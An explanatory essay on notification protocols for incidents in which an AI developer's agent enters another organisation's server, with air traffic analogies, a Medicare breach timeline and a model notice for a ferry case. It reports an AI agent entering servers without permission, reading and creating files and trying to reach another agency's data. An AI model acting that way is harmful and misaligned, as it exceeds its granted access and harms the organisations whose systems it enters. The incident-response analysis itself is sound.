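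For urgent notices, one contact in each country, with a fallback, seems better than several. The receiving government can pass the notice to its own agencies, which it knows better than a foreign developer does. Several contacts would improve the chance that somebody reacts, and Wei and Heim note that the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. But they also describe 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 separate requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap.

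Ortega proposes that the developer give first notice within 24 hours of discovering the incident. Ortega argues that a developer may need some time to consult experts, but that the government may have to start containing the incident quickly. Other American industries have similar deadlines. Nuclear plants must report within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and genetic engineering laboratories must report within 24 hours of an organism escaping containment. Airlines must report accidents immediately.

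Lehane says some governments want to know as soon as OpenAI does, while others want "a really deep analysis" first. Wei and Heim think a phased report may suit severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and details later. That would serve both groups if the governments that want analysis first don't mind an early notice they can put aside.

The deadline should run from an event with a clear date, such as staff opening an internal case file, because that date is harder to dispute than the date of "discovery", which California uses. Air traffic controllers telephone the estimate for a flight no more than 30 minutes ahead, presumably because an earlier estimate would often be wrong. A developer has less reason to wait, because its agent has already entered the server and the developer can state in the first notice what remains uncertain.

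### The first notice and the reply

Ortega suggests a brief form that covers the events leading up to the incident, its effects and what the developer has done about it. An organisation that has to find an intruder on its own server needs more:

- times and network addresses that it can look up in its logs
- anything the system may have left behind
- whether the system entered other organisations
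- what the sender doesn't know
- what the sender wants it to do.

A longer form takes longer to fill in, so the sender should be able to mark any item "not yet known" and send the form anyway. Information Age quotes the part of OpenAI's email explaining how the model got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions. The model read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The quoted passages don't cover the model's attempt that morning to get into another health agency's data.

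The form should also record who has confirmed each fact. Two weeks after OpenAI mentioned the test file, Albanese said a claim that the agent had written files to the server was still under investigation. He may have meant other files, but a shared list would have made clear which files he meant.

The parties have to choose between an automatic acknowledgement and a reply from a person. An automatic reply is instant and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show that anyone has read the message. A reply from a person takes more effort, particularly at night. There is a similar distinction in the air traffic template. Some handoffs require a telephone line that connects within two seconds in 99% of cases, and Cojocariu points out that the call connects without any action from the receiving controller.

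A reasonable clause would require a named person to reply within four hours with a detail that the sender hadn't given, much as the controller does with the aircraft's destination. The ferry company, for example, might name the software on the server at the address in the notice. If nobody replies in time, the sender calls.

The protocol must require the receiver to say, in a separate reply, whether it accepts responsibility. In the air traffic template, a centre that can't accept a flight as offered must say so and state the conditions under which it will. A national point of contact might similarly reply that it will find the server's owner but has no power to take the server offline. The developer would then know that nobody has accepted responsibility for taking it offline.

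When two organisations barely know each other, silence should count as refusal, and the sender should be able to escalate to a named senior official after a set time. Treating silence as acceptance would stop an agency from avoiding work by ignoring its messages, but these organisations lack the safeguards that air traffic controllers have when they transfer flights without speaking. Controllers do this only for some flights, and only if their radar coverage overlaps, a direct line is available and the aircraft are far enough apart. The receiving controller can also end the arrangement at any time, normally with some notice.

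### Who acts in the meantime

When controllers hand over a flight by telephone, the sending controller stays in contact with the aircraft until the receiving controller agrees to take responsibility. The equivalent for a developer is to keep the agent switched off, preserve the logs, answer questions and keep trying to reach the receiver. Unlike a controller, who can hold the aircraft, the developer can't contain the whole problem, because part of it is already on someone else's server.

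The protocol should forbid a developer from having its agent go back in and remove the program it left, unless the owner agrees. Removing the program could prevent further damage if the owner doesn't answer for days, but it would be another unauthorised entry and could destroy evidence or break the booking system. A national authority may be able to isolate the server lawfully, and the letter should state whether the authority can do so.

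### Evidence, disputes and publication

Both sides should keep their logs until they have closed the case. Deciding how much to share is harder, because raw logs let the receiver check the developer's account but may contain trade secrets or other people's data. The developer should at least share the commands its agent sent to the receiver's server, since the receiver needs them to look for damage. An outside examiner whom both sides trust could read the rest and answer questions about it.

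The letter should also limit what the receiver may do with the notice. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits. Wei and Heim also warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect litigation. But complete protection would let a company escape the consequences of serious negligence by reporting it first. One compromise is to protect the notice itself but let authorities use the same facts if they learn them elsewhere.

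Australia hasn't settled what limits, if any, apply to the use of information in incident reports. The government's November announcement of a reporting duty didn't address them, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

Under the air traffic template, two sides that disagree try to settle the matter themselves before referring it to more senior levels of their national aviation administrations. This is fine for a dispute about wording, but too slow if the question is whether an agent still has access to a hospital's server. The template resolves conflicting data faster, by giving what controllers tell each other by voice precedence over what their computers exchange.

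An AI handoff protocol could say whose records take precedence. It might rely on the server owner's logs for what happened on the server, and on the developer's logs for what instructions the agent had. If the logs are incomplete, both sides could act on the more serious version of events until they know more. This will cause some unnecessary shutdowns, so the protocol should set a time for reviewing the decision.

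The two sides' interests differ most over publication. A mutual veto, which Services Australia's security chief wanted in the case of the Medicare breach, could keep a matter secret indefinitely. If either side can publish whenever it likes, a developer may reveal a flaw before the owner has repaired it. A fair compromise is a veto that expires. For example, neither side would publish for 14 days without the other's consent, and after that either could publish with a day's notice.

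According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible" for cases on the slow track of its disclosure framework. Whatever the parties decide about publication, the letter should allow private warnings to other organisations at risk without anyone's consent.

### Closure, exercises and changes

Each side can confirm only part of the closure. The owner can check that the program is gone and the hole repaired, and the developer can check that it has stopped the agent and looked for other victims. A joint closure takes longer than separate ones, but it requires somebody to compare the two records, which would have revealed the mistake in the English Channel. The clause should require an answer to every item in the first notice and state what would reopen the case.

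The air traffic template has no heading for exercises, probably because controllers use the letter every day. An AI protocol may go unused for a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a contact's details change and nobody updates the letter. After a year, the probability that the details are out of date is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

A monthly test message would reveal the problem within about a month. Unannounced tests at night measure readiness better than planned ones, but staff may resent them, and someone might mistake a realistic test for a real intrusion and shut down a service. Clearly labelled monthly test messages and one planned exercise a year would be a sensible start.

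The template's division between main text and annexes is useful here too. Ministers and executives could sign the duties in the main text, while the people on duty could update telephone numbers in the annexes the same day. The letter also needs a notice period for cancellation, so that a company that buys the developer can't drop the developer's commitments overnight.

Several clauses would differ in a letter between two regulators or between two developers:

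| Clause | Two regulators | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that may affect the other country | A behaviour or weakness that the other's models may share |
| Start of the deadline | When the regulator receives a credible report | When staff open a case file |
| Acceptance | The receiver takes on the duty to warn organisations in its country | The receiver agrees to search its own logs; the sender still warns the victim |
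| Confidentiality | National secrecy and public records laws | Trade secrets and competition law |
| Disagreement | Senior officials, then ministries | Named executives, then an outside body chosen in advance |
| Publication | Advance notice to the other government | Each publishes its own incidents |

Regulators usually depend on a company for the facts, so they need a clause that lets the receiving regulator put questions to the developer through the sending regulator. Developers can stop their own agents at once, but they need to word the letter so that it covers safety warnings but not discussions of release plans.

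### The Medicare dates with a protocol

Ortega's proposal as written wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach. It concerns serious threats to national security from publicly released models, although Ortega mentions that the same approach could apply to internal models. The notice would also have gone to a government agency, presumably an American one in OpenAI's case. But suppose OpenAI and the Australian government had signed a letter with the same 24-hour deadline, counted from the internal record of 12 August.

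OpenAI would have had to write by 13 August, 28 days before it did. Both dates were Thursdays, so the rest of the timeline can move four weeks earlier. If OpenAI had used the same inbox and the agency had worked at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline on 18 August.

If the letter had also required a named person to acknowledge the notice within four hours, OpenAI would have known by 6.42am that nobody had read its email, and it could have telephoned the agency's operation centre. Somebody would have seen the notice only about 31 hours sooner, but the work would have started before the weekend. Staff actually started checking the flaw on a Monday and took the portal offline on the Tuesday evening. If they had started on the previous Thursday, they might have finished on the Friday.

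| | Actual dates | With 24-hour notice | With 24-hour notice and acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has the breach on file | 12 August | 12 August | 12 August |
| Notice | 10 September | 13 August | 13 August |
| Somebody reads it | 11 September | 14 August | 13 August |
| Portal goes offline | 15 September | 18 August | 14 August |
| Days since the breach | 88 | 60 | 56 |

In the last column, 54 of the 56 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Neither clause would have shortened that period. A duty to monitor agents while they run, or to search their logs every week, might have shortened it, but that is a rule about detection and does not involve the receiver.

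The saving of 28 days depends on when the 24-hour deadline starts. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but may have known about it earlier, in which case a prompt notice would have saved more time. But if the deadline had started only when OpenAI was "confident", the company could have argued that it was still validating the facts in September, and the limit might have saved no time.

### What to do without a protocol

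A developer can adopt many of these clauses by itself. OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy is a one-sided procedure of this kind for flaws in other firms' software. A company can set its own trigger, deadline and form, but it can't make a stranger acknowledge or accept anything. Somebody who has found a problem today and has no agreement with the receiver can still do five things:

1. Send the facts you have, and say which ones are missing.
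2. Use two separate channels.
3. Ask for a named person to accept the next task.
4. Keep acting until that person does.
5. Record how and when the matter ended.

The first message needs only enough detail for the receiver to start looking. Lawyers may reasonably want to review it, but they should have a time limit of a few hours. They can approve it more easily if it keeps to observed facts and avoids guesses about blame.

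The two channels should not depend on the same person. A call to the company's switchboard or a message to the national cybersecurity authority can back up an email. Some organisations also list a security contact in a security.txt file on their websites. If the receiver works in another language, a machine translation below the original is better than none.

The head of security in the ferry case could send something like this:

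> **Subject: Our software entered your booking server. Please call today.** I am head of security at [company]. On 3 March, between 14:10 and 14:50 UTC, one of our AI agents entered your booking server from [network address] without permission. It copied some files and left a program called [file name], which may still be there. We have stopped the agent. We don't yet know which files it copied or whether the program has run. Please save your logs, disconnect the server if you safely can, and look for the program. To check that this message is genuine, you can call the main number on our website and ask for me. I have told Chile's cybersecurity authorities. Please reply with the name of the person who will take charge of the server. I will try to reach you every four hours until you do. We are keeping our records and checking whether the agent entered other systems. I will send an update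 by 18:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

The ferry company's technicians can check the times, address and file name against their own logs, which is the best safeguard against their dismissing the story as a hoax. They shouldn't use a telephone number or link from the message to check who sent it, since a fraudster would supply those too.

If a technician replies "thanks, we'll look into it", the head of security still doesn't know whether anyone has accepted the task. She can ask, "Are you now in charge of checking the server, and when will you finish?" If the technician says no, she should ask who is. She shouldn't insist that the company accept everything at once, since someone who agrees only to disconnect the server is already taking on the most urgent part.

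Until someone accepts, she keeps the agent off and keeps calling, trying a different person or channel each time. After a day without an answer, she could ask the company that hosts the server, or her own country's cybersecurity authority, to make contact. She should tell each of them who else she has approached, so they don't all assume somebody else is dealing with it.

The receiver can help even if the sender's message is poor. It should reply with a name and telephone number, say what it will and won't do, and ask where else the system went.

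To close the case, the head of security writes down what the ferry company found, who confirmed it and when, and sends the company a copy to correct. If the company doesn't answer, she can close only her own part. She should record each attempt to reach the company, tell the Chilean authorities that the server may still contain the program, and set a date to try again.
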